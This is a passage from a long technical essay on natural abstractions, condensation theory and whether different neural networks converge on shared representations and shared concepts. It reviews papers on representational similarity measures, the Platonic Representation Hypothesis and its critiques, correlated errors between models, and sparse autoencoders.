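### Two thousand coin flips and a box of gas

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$, the bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the nearly redundant variable.

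Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The redundancy error is small because both batches will almost certainly have the same median unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. As a rough check, they estimate that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. Those biases make up 6% of the range, and the uncertainty there is roughly one bit, which gives an average of 0.06 bits.

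By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. One can do better here, because the median is an exact function of the first batch. Once you know the bias, the second batch tells you nothing more about the first, so

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) \approx 0.058 .$$

The actual value is about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large in this case.

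The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. It tells you only that heads came up more often, so you would still expect many more heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first than after seeing 510. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias is an approximate natural latent, using the example of a die. They treat the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as the two parts, because the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows and would be very loose if each roll were a part.

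But the fit is only rough when measured in bits. No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so Carol has to round it. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, either batch alone leaves about 0.3 of the original 3.4 bits of uncertainty about the rounded bias. Rounding also discards detail that both batches reveal, which leaves more than half a bit of dependence between them unexplained. Finer rounding would leave less dependence unexplained but more uncertainty about the rounded bias.

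Temperature is a cleaner example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, you can estimate the temperature very precisely from any small chunk that still contains a huge number of molecules, so temperature is redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about a distant chunk, so temperature also mediates.

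The two parts can also be one system at two different times. Suppose someone photographs a glass jar of marbles, shakes it thoroughly and photographs it again. If you can count the marbles of each colour in either photograph, those counts are redundant. The two arrangements have nothing else in common, so the counts also mediate. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever one component of a system stays fixed while the rest mixes, as in the jar.

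### Which concepts always translate

The second theorem is that, under the assumptions above, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction follows from the first theorem. Bob's variable mediates by assumption. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it.

The other direction holds because Bob could use either raw observation, $X_1$ or $X_2$, as his latent variable. $X_1$ qualifies because once you know it, learning $X_2$ can't tell you anything more about it, and the same argument works for $X_2$. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone. That makes it redundant, and since it also mediates, it is a natural latent.

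If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's variable is a function of the other's, so they have the same concept under different names. Wentworth and Lorell think scientists could use this to protect their concepts against future changes of theory. Suppose an old theory uses a natural latent to correctly predict two parts of the world. Any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how those parts depend on each other must contain enough information to recover the old concept.

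A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, meaning every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, meaning it determines every other redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to use natural latents for this reason. A system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should pass on as little as possible, and a system that has to cope with losing any one input should rely on information that the other inputs also contain. This argument is plausible, but they don't prove it.

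### From the theorems to an inventory

The theorems apply only if the two agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they may disagree about the rest of the world. A person and a pretrained model often don't. If a model is better than a gardener at predicting which seedlings will survive, the theorems don't apply to the variables they use for seedlings. The theorems also cover only agents that have finished learning, so they don't establish how much data or computation a learner needs to reach a natural latent.

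Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the left and right halves of each tank photograph. Either half shows the weather, so brightness is redundant. But if a tank stands entirely in the left half, the right half may give no sign of it, so "contains a tank" isn't redundant. With this division, brightness (the proxy) is closer to a natural latent than "contains a tank" (the intended concept). If the parts are instead the front and back of whatever stands in the clearing, you can usually recognise a tank from either.

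Even a simple physical system can be divided into variables in more than one reasonable way. Two beads on a wire, for example, might both be near the left end or both near the right, each jiggling a little. Either bead's position tells you which end they are at. But you could also describe the wire by the midpoint between the beads and the gap between them. If both jiggles follow the same bell curve, the midpoint and the gap are independent, so there is no dependence between them for a latent variable to explain. Things mostly affect their neighbours, which is a good reason to divide a system into parts in separate places, and so to prefer the beads, but physicists use midpoints as well. It is even less clear how to divide up a story about cruelty.

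A natural latent may also not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity you can compute from either part accounts for all the dependence between them. Suppose two gardeners each call half of all plants weeds and agree about 90% of them. They could probably talk about weeds without much trouble, but their verdicts have no exact natural latent. Every combination of verdicts sometimes occurs, so anything you could compute with certainty from either verdict would have to be the same for every plant, and it couldn't explain why they usually agree. Approximation doesn't help much. If you use the first gardener's verdict as the latent, knowing the second verdict still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of one bit. Using no variable at all leaves 0.53 bits of dependence unexplained.

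The proof of the second theorem also shows that a concept can be guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent variable and still be missing from the list of his concepts. If Bob uses the raw data $X_1$ as his latent variable, Alice's concept is a function of it, but so is every other way of sorting values of $X_1$, and Bob need not have any of them as a separate concept. The function may also be impractical to compute. If Bob encrypts every photograph with the same key and then forgets the key, his files still determine whether each photograph shows a tank, but nobody could work that out from them.

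### Condensation

In his 2025 theory of condensation, Sam Eisenstat arrives at shared concepts by considering how to organise information for later use. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. Efficiency is measured by the total amount of text in the notebooks fetched, regardless of how much is stored.

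Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population growth each explain differential equations. When a visitor asks about both subjects, the clerk has to carry the same explanation twice. The clerk would carry less if the explanation had its own notebook, tagged with both subjects. This is a reason to give each piece of shared information its own notebook, and these notebooks play the role of concepts.

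In the mathematical version, latent variables replace notebooks and entropy replaces length. The total entropy of the latent variables used to answer a set of questions can't be lower than the information in the answers. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. He proved that if two arrangements of the same data are both close to perfect, their latent variables approximately correspond.

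*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word's identity within the topic. The table shows how many bits one has to read to answer each question under three ways of organizing them.

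| Question | Minimum | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the third column of figures matches the minimum in every row. In the last column, the topic isn't filed under word 1, so word 1 has to be stored whole, and answering a question about words 1 and 2 means reading the topic twice.

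The topic is also a natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once you know it. Condensation adds a way to handle concepts that only some of the observations share. A text might have one topic for the whole page and another for each paragraph, and a good condensation would keep them separate.

How closely two condensations correspond depends on how well separated their concepts are. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match if each concept bears on many observations and no two concepts bear on nearly the same ones. Without that separation, he can conclude only that a few variables in one condensation together determine each variable in the other. His example is a random walk, in which a point moves up or down one step at a time. Two people summarise the walk by recording its position at different moments. Neither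 summary contains the other, but a few positions from one give a good idea of any position in the other. This weaker result is still useful for hypothesis enumeration, because a search through combinations of a few listed concepts could reach the intended one.

It isn't clear how many real cases the theory covers. Eisenstat's worked example of a condensation with well-separated concepts involves observations that mix the rolls of several biased dice, and he says he would like less artificial examples. He also sees reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene won't have this kind of condensation, which matters because photographs are among the most common things people label. In a picture of a tree, for example, one variable might describe the tree's overall position and shape, and another the details of a branch. If the branch is large, the observations that reveal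 one variable will overlap heavily with those that reveal the other.

Demski adds that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. A clerk could need a thousand years to work out an answer from a very short notebook and still get a perfect score, so condensation doesn't solve the problem of the lost encryption key. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to speak of what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent things. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a single correct set of variables, up to relabelling.

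Kirchner has also applied the scoring rule to small language models. In artificial data with seven planted on/off concepts, each on 15% of the time, a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts would give. It did better than principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. The methods ranked in the same order on the opening words of children's stories, but the gaps were smaller.

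But PCA did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first in a list. The sparse autoencoder used its few entries on single words, such as "gym" and "pen", whereas PCA divided the 50 words into broad groups. So the reading method can break information that a model clearly holds into fragments that nobody would list as the intended concept.

Kirchner found almost nothing shared across word positions in random passages from the web. He attributes this to his choice of word positions as the parts, and suggests that grammatical units might work better. This fits the worry that results depend on how one divides the data. These tests compare ways of reading one model at a time. Kirchner says he hasn't tested whether two good condensations find the same concepts, and coverage would rely on that claim.

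### Do useful abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that learners who share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike. The essay varies the learner in four ways.

- Senses: of two systems that watch the same scene, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue".
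- Surroundings: someone who has never met a laptop won't have the concept of one.
- Constraints: a system with unlimited memory can store what to do in every situation and needs no summaries at all.
- Goals: honeybees have a use for the dance that tells them where nectar is, and people mostly don't.

The author illustrates the last two points with a simple game. A player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of pixels and can switch any pixel between black and white. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If this player has to be a short program, it will probably develop the concept "top half", but if it has room for 36 separate instructions, it doesn't need to. A second player scores points for a white outer rim and a black inner square. It will probably develop the concepts "rim" and "inner square" instead, even though it sees the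 same grid and has the same memory limit.

If convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, the hypothesis comes close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts. If someone proposes an abstraction, the author offers to design a system that would lack it.

Wentworth replied in the comments, agreeing that the systems must share an environment but denying that they need similar senses. He expects that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they found both concepts useful as their science advanced. He also denied that the systems need similar goals or constraints, as long as these reward fairly general abilities and the systems acquire those abilities. A weaker or more specialised system will typically use only some of the natural abstractions,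 and similar goals or senses make it more likely that two such systems use the same ones.

He also explained why a capable system would use natural abstractions. A system can reason correctly without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but this might take exponentially more computation or data. To reason both correctly and efficiently, it has to use them. The player with 36 separate instructions can manage without "top half" only because its world is so small.

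This is a good answer for concepts such as temperature and less good for "top half". If the pixels start with independent random colours, no part of the grid tells you anything about another, so the grid has no nontrivial natural latent. The concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule. "Weed" may be like this too, since a potato is a weed among the beans but not in its own bed because of what the gardener wants. One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* noted that if both players shared a grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. By the same reasoning, "weed" is useful to a model that has to predict gardeners, but only because gardeners are part of its environment.

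The essay also raises the question of whether learning the bees' concepts on purpose should count as convergence. Researchers worked out what the honeybee dance means, but only after years of deliberate study. So people can acquire the concept, but an inventory of a model's concepts contains only those it has already acquired. Similarly, if Wentworth is right in his reply that only very general and capable systems use nearly all the natural abstractions, sometimes picking them up as they go, a given pretrained model may lack some that it could have learned.

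Wentworth's defence also relies on the natural abstractions being a discrete set, so that even weak systems choose from the same options instead of each settling at a different point on a continuum. The theorems support this only in part. Any two exact natural latents for a given pair of observables are equivalent, but different pairs can have different natural latents, and the theorems don't rule out that gradually changing the choice of observables gradually changes the concept. Alex Altair suggested a weaker version, in which small changes in a system's goals make only small changes to its abstractions. Stating this precisely would require a way to measure how far apart two sets of abstractions are.

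The formal definition doesn't cover everything that people find natural, either. Another commenter offered the counting numbers as obvious natural abstractions. But if the parts are three cups on a table, you can't tell from any single cup that there are three, so "three" isn't redundant. It would be redundant if the parts were two photographs of the table, so the result again depends largely on the choice of parts.

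Wentworth said he would regard the hypothesis as false if systems with general abilities shared an environment but failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

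## Whether different models arrange the world in the same way

Wentworth's condition for calling the hypothesis false applies to systems with general abilities that share an environment. Large pretrained networks roughly fit that description, and there are now enough of them to compare. Researchers can't compare their representations number by number, because if two networks each turn a photograph of a collie into a thousand numbers, the hundredth number in one has no special connection with the hundredth in the other. They instead compare how the networks arrange a whole set of inputs, checking, for example, whether both place the collie nearer to a poodle than to a van. Representational similarity is a measure of how closely two such arrangements match.

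### Neighbours, distances and tables of similarities

The simplest measure is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. A researcher gives both models the same $n$ items and finds, for each item $i$, the $k$ other items closest to it in each model. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are these sets for models A and B, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose the items are a collie, a poodle, a cat, a van, a lorry and a tank, and we compare each item's $k = 2$ nearest neighbours. Model A puts the poodle and the cat closest to the collie, and model B puts the poodle and the van closest. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the collie scores 0.5. If the other five items score 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the overlap is the average of all six scores, 0.75. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, where $n$ is the number of items. That is 0.4 here and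 about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

To compare two models with representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers list the distance between every pair of items in each model and compute the correlation between the two lists, often after replacing the distances with their ranks.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how closely two tables of similarities between items match, from 0 to 1, after subtracting averages so that a constant offset doesn't count. The directions along which the items vary most dominate the score, so two models that separate animals from vehicles in the same way can score highly even if they arrange the animals differently.

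All three measures can also compare a vision model with a language model, as long as each picture has a caption. The vision model processes the pictures and the language model processes the captions. If pictures 3 and 8 are neighbours in the vision model, researchers can check whether captions 3 and 8 are neighbours in the language model.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, networks trained on either should come to represent the world they both depict.

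Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by which ten photographs each model placed nearest to each photograph in a set of 1,000 photographs of places. They also rated each model by how many of 19 other image tasks it could solve. The models that solved the most tasks grouped the photographs similarly, while the weaker models differed more from one another. But only 17 of the models had a modern design, and many of the others had learned from synthetic images, so the strong models may resemble one another partly because they learned from similar photographs.

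Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the pictures that the vision models placed close together. This happened even though the language models had learned from text alone and most of the vision models had learned without captions. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

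"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence between models' representations. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for a model that does only one. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

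They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where the left-hand side is the similarity between observations $a$ and $b$, $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together, and $c$ is a constant. Things that often occur together end up close together. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, each of which identifies the event, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. Networks that learn from either will then arrive at the same similarities.

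Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A description of a total eclipse leaves out much of what people see, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore expect representations of two sources to converge only as far as the information they share allows. In line with this, they found that more detailed captions increased the overlap between representations of pictures and text.

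Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections to the argument. The probabilities may differ from one training set to another. A representation with a few thousand numbers can reproduce the probabilities for billions of items only if those probabilities follow an unusually simple pattern, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that they do. It is also unclear why the argument should apply to language models, which learn differently.

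### Scores that rise with a model's size

Capable models also tend to be large, and size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

One comes from a model's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each item. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance apart. Two tables of similarities then look alike even if the points have nothing to do with each other, because in both tables each item resembles itself and little else. For $n$ items represented by $d$ purely random numbers each, the basic version of CKA, called linear CKA, comes out at about

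$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two meaningless representations of 1,024 items would score about 0.5 with 1,024 numbers per item, and about 0.89 with eight times as many. But the chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on how many numbers there are per item.

The other comes from depth. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Researchers therefore usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 50.

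To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that pictures and captions no longer correspond. They recompute the score for every pair of layers, take the best one and repeat this with many different shuffles. This yields a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time. If $s$ is the original score, the corrected one is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

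With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a perfect score stays 1. The shuffling uses the models' actual representations, so there is no need to assume that they look like random numbers.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for convergence in overall arrangement largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 is still not close to zero.

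The models also did not agree on distances between close neighbours, as measured after the correction by a version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. Under this hypothesis, capable models converge on which items are neighbours but need not agree on how far apart any two items are. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and follows from it, since two models with identical arrangements would also have identical neighbours.

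### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

An item's nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very near. A set of 1,024 assorted pictures may contain only two cars, so a vision model and a language model will both match one with the other. Among a million pictures, a car may have a closer neighbour in each model, but a different one, such as a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

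*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With 1,024 items, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama shared an average of 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items, they shared only 0.8%. Chance would give less than one in a million, so some agreement remains.

The test becomes stricter as the collection grows, because ten neighbours are then a smaller share of it. That alone doesn't explain the fall in overlap. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

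The rising trend that Huh and colleagues found also levelled off when Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that beat the strongest of the original set on tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge or logic were not correspondingly closer to DINOv2. A straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average every time. The trend partly continued on two measures of text prediction and common sense, where recent models have little room left to improve. Koepke and colleagues tested only one family of vision models, so language models might still come closer to better vision models.

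Short captions may account for some of the disagreement between language and vision models, because a language model can't use details that a caption omits. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested machine-written captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand classes. They used the agreement between vision models given the same photographs as a ceiling. Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Agreement then reached 83–92% of the ceiling on one similarity measure, CKA, and only 51–58% on another, RSA.

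These figures differ because the measures emphasise different things. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions along which the photographs varied most, RSA between language and vision was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the remaining directions. Adding these also made each reduced representation more like the full one it came from, so they aren't just noise. The language and vision models each arrange the finer details consistently, but in different ways.

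Koepke and colleagues found that within single ImageNet classes, RSA between language and vision reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a larger share than for the collection as a whole. This complicates their claim that the gap is largest for the finest details. A language model given a detailed caption for each photograph can apparently reproduce a good part of a vision model's arrangement of a single class. However, the ceiling may be lower within a class, which would make a given share of it easier to reach.

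### What counts as a local match

Gröger and colleagues take neighbour overlap as evidence that models agree locally, while Koepke and colleagues take it as a sign that the models agree on broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, which would be 150,000 pictures in a collection of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap stays stable as the collection grows if one always compares the nearest 1%, and collapses only if one keeps comparing the nearest ten.

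Gröger and colleagues call the agreement local because it concerns only each item's nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbours are not close enough to show detailed agreement. In a small collection, the ten pictures nearest to a collie might include cats and horses, so a match between two models' neighbours would show only that both can recognise an animal. Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement that survives the correction and the global agreement that largely vanishes both reflect the same coarse overlap.

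Koepke and colleagues' reading is more useful for hypothesis enumeration. A proxy concept often differs from the intended one on cases that are otherwise much alike, such as two X-rays of collapsed lungs, only one of which shows a drain. Agreement on the nearest 1% is weak evidence that two models both separate such cases. But the strictest test can also mislead, because the ten closest of 15 million pictures may differ between models due to camera angle or background, which few labels depend on.

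### Shared links and shared attributes

Neighbour overlap also differs from CKA in that it depends only on which items are neighbours, whereas CKA depends on how similar the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference matters more than whether a measure is local or global.

To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest possible total length of links, and then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction for chance, the overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of models, and more capable models generally shared more links. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between this measure and neighbour overlap was 0.968.

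Some of this correlation follows from the definition of a minimum spanning tree, which always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the measure is less global than it sounds. It also uses the same small collection, so it does not address Koepke and colleagues' objection.

You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between models. A lenient rule gave half credit to a link twice as long in one model as in the other, and the scores kept 86% of their value for neighbours and 83% for the tree. A stricter rule gave about 39% of full credit for a 10% difference in length, and the scores kept 39% and 35%. When a 10% difference earned almost nothing, they kept about 6%. The models thus seem to agree roughly, but not precisely, on the distances between items that both treat as close. You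 and colleagues put more weight on the finding that more capable models no longer agreed much better than weaker ones once the rule was strict.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that a model represents each object as a sum of its attributes, which for a collie might include furry, four-legged and domestic. Every good model learns the same attributes but weights them differently, depending on its design and training. Objects that share many attributes will then be neighbours in every model, while the exact distances depend on the weights.

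They tested this on 30 sets of representations from models of text, images or both. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each set and compared the resulting sparse descriptions of the items. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between these descriptions than between the original representations, especially when one model processed pictures and the other captions. This supports the idea that the agreement comes from attributes, although it doesn't show that any particular attribute is the same in both models. The models had at most four billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, while the largest language models have over a trillion.

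Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree less about rare words than about common ones. Disagreement rose roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does, so a word a hundred times rarer than another would have ten times the error. The pattern persisted when they compared only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. If it holds for concepts too, models will agree least about those that seldom come up in their training data.

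### Shared data and shared mistakes

Agreement between models is evidence about the structure of the world only to the extent that the models reached it independently, but many models learned from the same material. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from Wikipedia, books and parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

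Li and colleagues tested whether training on the same data makes models more alike. They trained pairs of small networks from scratch, varying the fraction of training examples the two networks had in common. A larger overlap generally led to more similar representations. This held for image classifiers, image-generating networks and small language models.

They also varied how much the tasks overlapped while keeping the data fixed. Both networks saw the same set of about 800,000 pictures, each containing a geometric shape and a digit in some colour. The tasks ranged from least similar, where one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, to most similar, where both learned to name the shape, digit and colour together. The networks were again more similar when their tasks overlapped more, as Huh and colleagues had predicted. Sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

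These experiments show that shared data can cause similarity, but not how much of the similarity between large models it explains. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained on sets of face pictures with no pictures in common still turned out very similar, though the sets came from the same kind of source.

Human choices may help explain why a network trained on pictures resembles one trained on text. Shared files can't explain it directly, but people took the pictures and wrote the text, and they tend to photograph things they also have words for. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce a broad match between categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with AI design. Developers often aim for human-like performance, so their models could converge on human-like representations even if quite different kinds of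 intelligence are possible.

Shared mistakes can help test whether agreement between models reflects the world, because converging on the truth gives two models no reason to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

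Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, where Kim and colleagues knew the designs. This means the models that should be closest to a shared picture of reality also tend to share more mistakes.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates how dependent the models are on one another, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that for each question, 70% of errors fall on one wrong option, 20% on another and 10% on the third. Two models that err independently would then agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will count as making the same error. Still, some pairs agree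 too often for these two effects to explain it fully. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also had 20 language models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. What counts as a good fit is partly a matter of opinion, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But if the people who gave the labels had a different idea of a good fit, the models' agreement with one another wouldn't be evidence that their inventories contained that idea.

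*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to establish what the structures represent. It appeals to the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a state inside a network occurs in response to both dogs and foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Finding the same state in a second network doesn't show which it represents, because both networks may have learned the same proxy. For the same reason, comparing lists of concepts from several models is a poor check for missing concepts if the models' training data had the same gaps.

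### From arrangements to coverage

Two models can arrange the same items very differently and still have the same concepts. Suppose both represent colour and shape along separate directions, but one spreads the colours out ten times as widely. A red lorry's nearest neighbour might be a red apple in that model and a blue lorry in the other. The two models would share few nearest neighbours, but both could still have the concepts "red" and "lorry". So the low overlap in neighbours between language and vision models doesn't show that either kind lacks the other's concepts.

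High similarity doesn't guarantee a shared concept either. A distinction that affects only a few items, or shifts many slightly, barely changes any of these measures. Two vision models could arrange a collection of chest X-rays almost identically even if only one represented whether a chest drain was present.

The evidence is most useful for concepts that draw broad distinctions. If models with different designs and different kinds of training data all place dogs close together and far from lorries, a method that reads out clusters or directions has a good chance of finding "dog" in any of them. The models may agree partly because they all learned from human data. In that case, the result is stronger evidence that models have the concepts humans use than that "dog" is a natural abstraction.

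Evidence that models arrange the world in the same way gives much less support to the claim that they have the concept "weed". Weeds and crops can look alike and have similar captions, so a model could place them side by side whether or not it had the gardener's concept. It could also place two stories side by side if they differed only in whether someone had a good enough reason to cause pain. Finding out whether models share concepts of this kind requires looking for the individual concepts inside them.

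## Whether different models contain the same individual concepts

Two models can arrange the same items identically and still yield different lists of concepts, because the same arrangement can be described with different axes. Suppose a model represents animals by two numbers, size and tameness. Horses are large and tame, wolves large and wild, hamsters small and tame, and rats small and wild, so the four kinds sit at the corners of a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one runs from rats to horses and the other from hamsters to wolves, and we might call them "useful on a farm" and "dangerous". The distances between the animals don't change, so neighbour overlap, RSA and CKA would all give the two versions a perfect score, even though the second list of concepts doesn't include "tame".

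### How a sparse autoencoder divides up a representation

Researchers usually make the list with a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns a model's representation $h$ of a piece of text into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

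Each number in $z$ measures how active one dictionary entry is, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that entry's direction in the model's space. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in the common TopK design, also zeroes everything except the $k$ largest. Training uses no labels and adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat{h}$ comes close to $h$ over millions or billions of words.

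Training for sparsity, meaning few active entries, favours one division of the space over another. In the animal example, activity can't be negative, so describing the animals by size and tameness takes four entries ("large", "small", "tame" and "wild"), two of which are active for each animal. A dictionary with one entry per corner, such as "large and tame", needs only one active entry per animal, so training favours it. "Tame" is then missing from the list, although anyone who thought of it could recover it by joining "large and tame" with "small and tame".

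The training data also limit what a dictionary can separate. If two features always occur together in the data, training for good reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A dictionary trained only on pictures in which every tank stands in bright light would therefore have the same problem as the original classifier. Some of a dictionary's structure also comes from the autoencoder's design. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that a simple autoencoder pushes entries that are active together towards right angles.

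### One model, different random seeds

If dictionary entries were simply the model's own concepts, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders all saw the same eight billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights.

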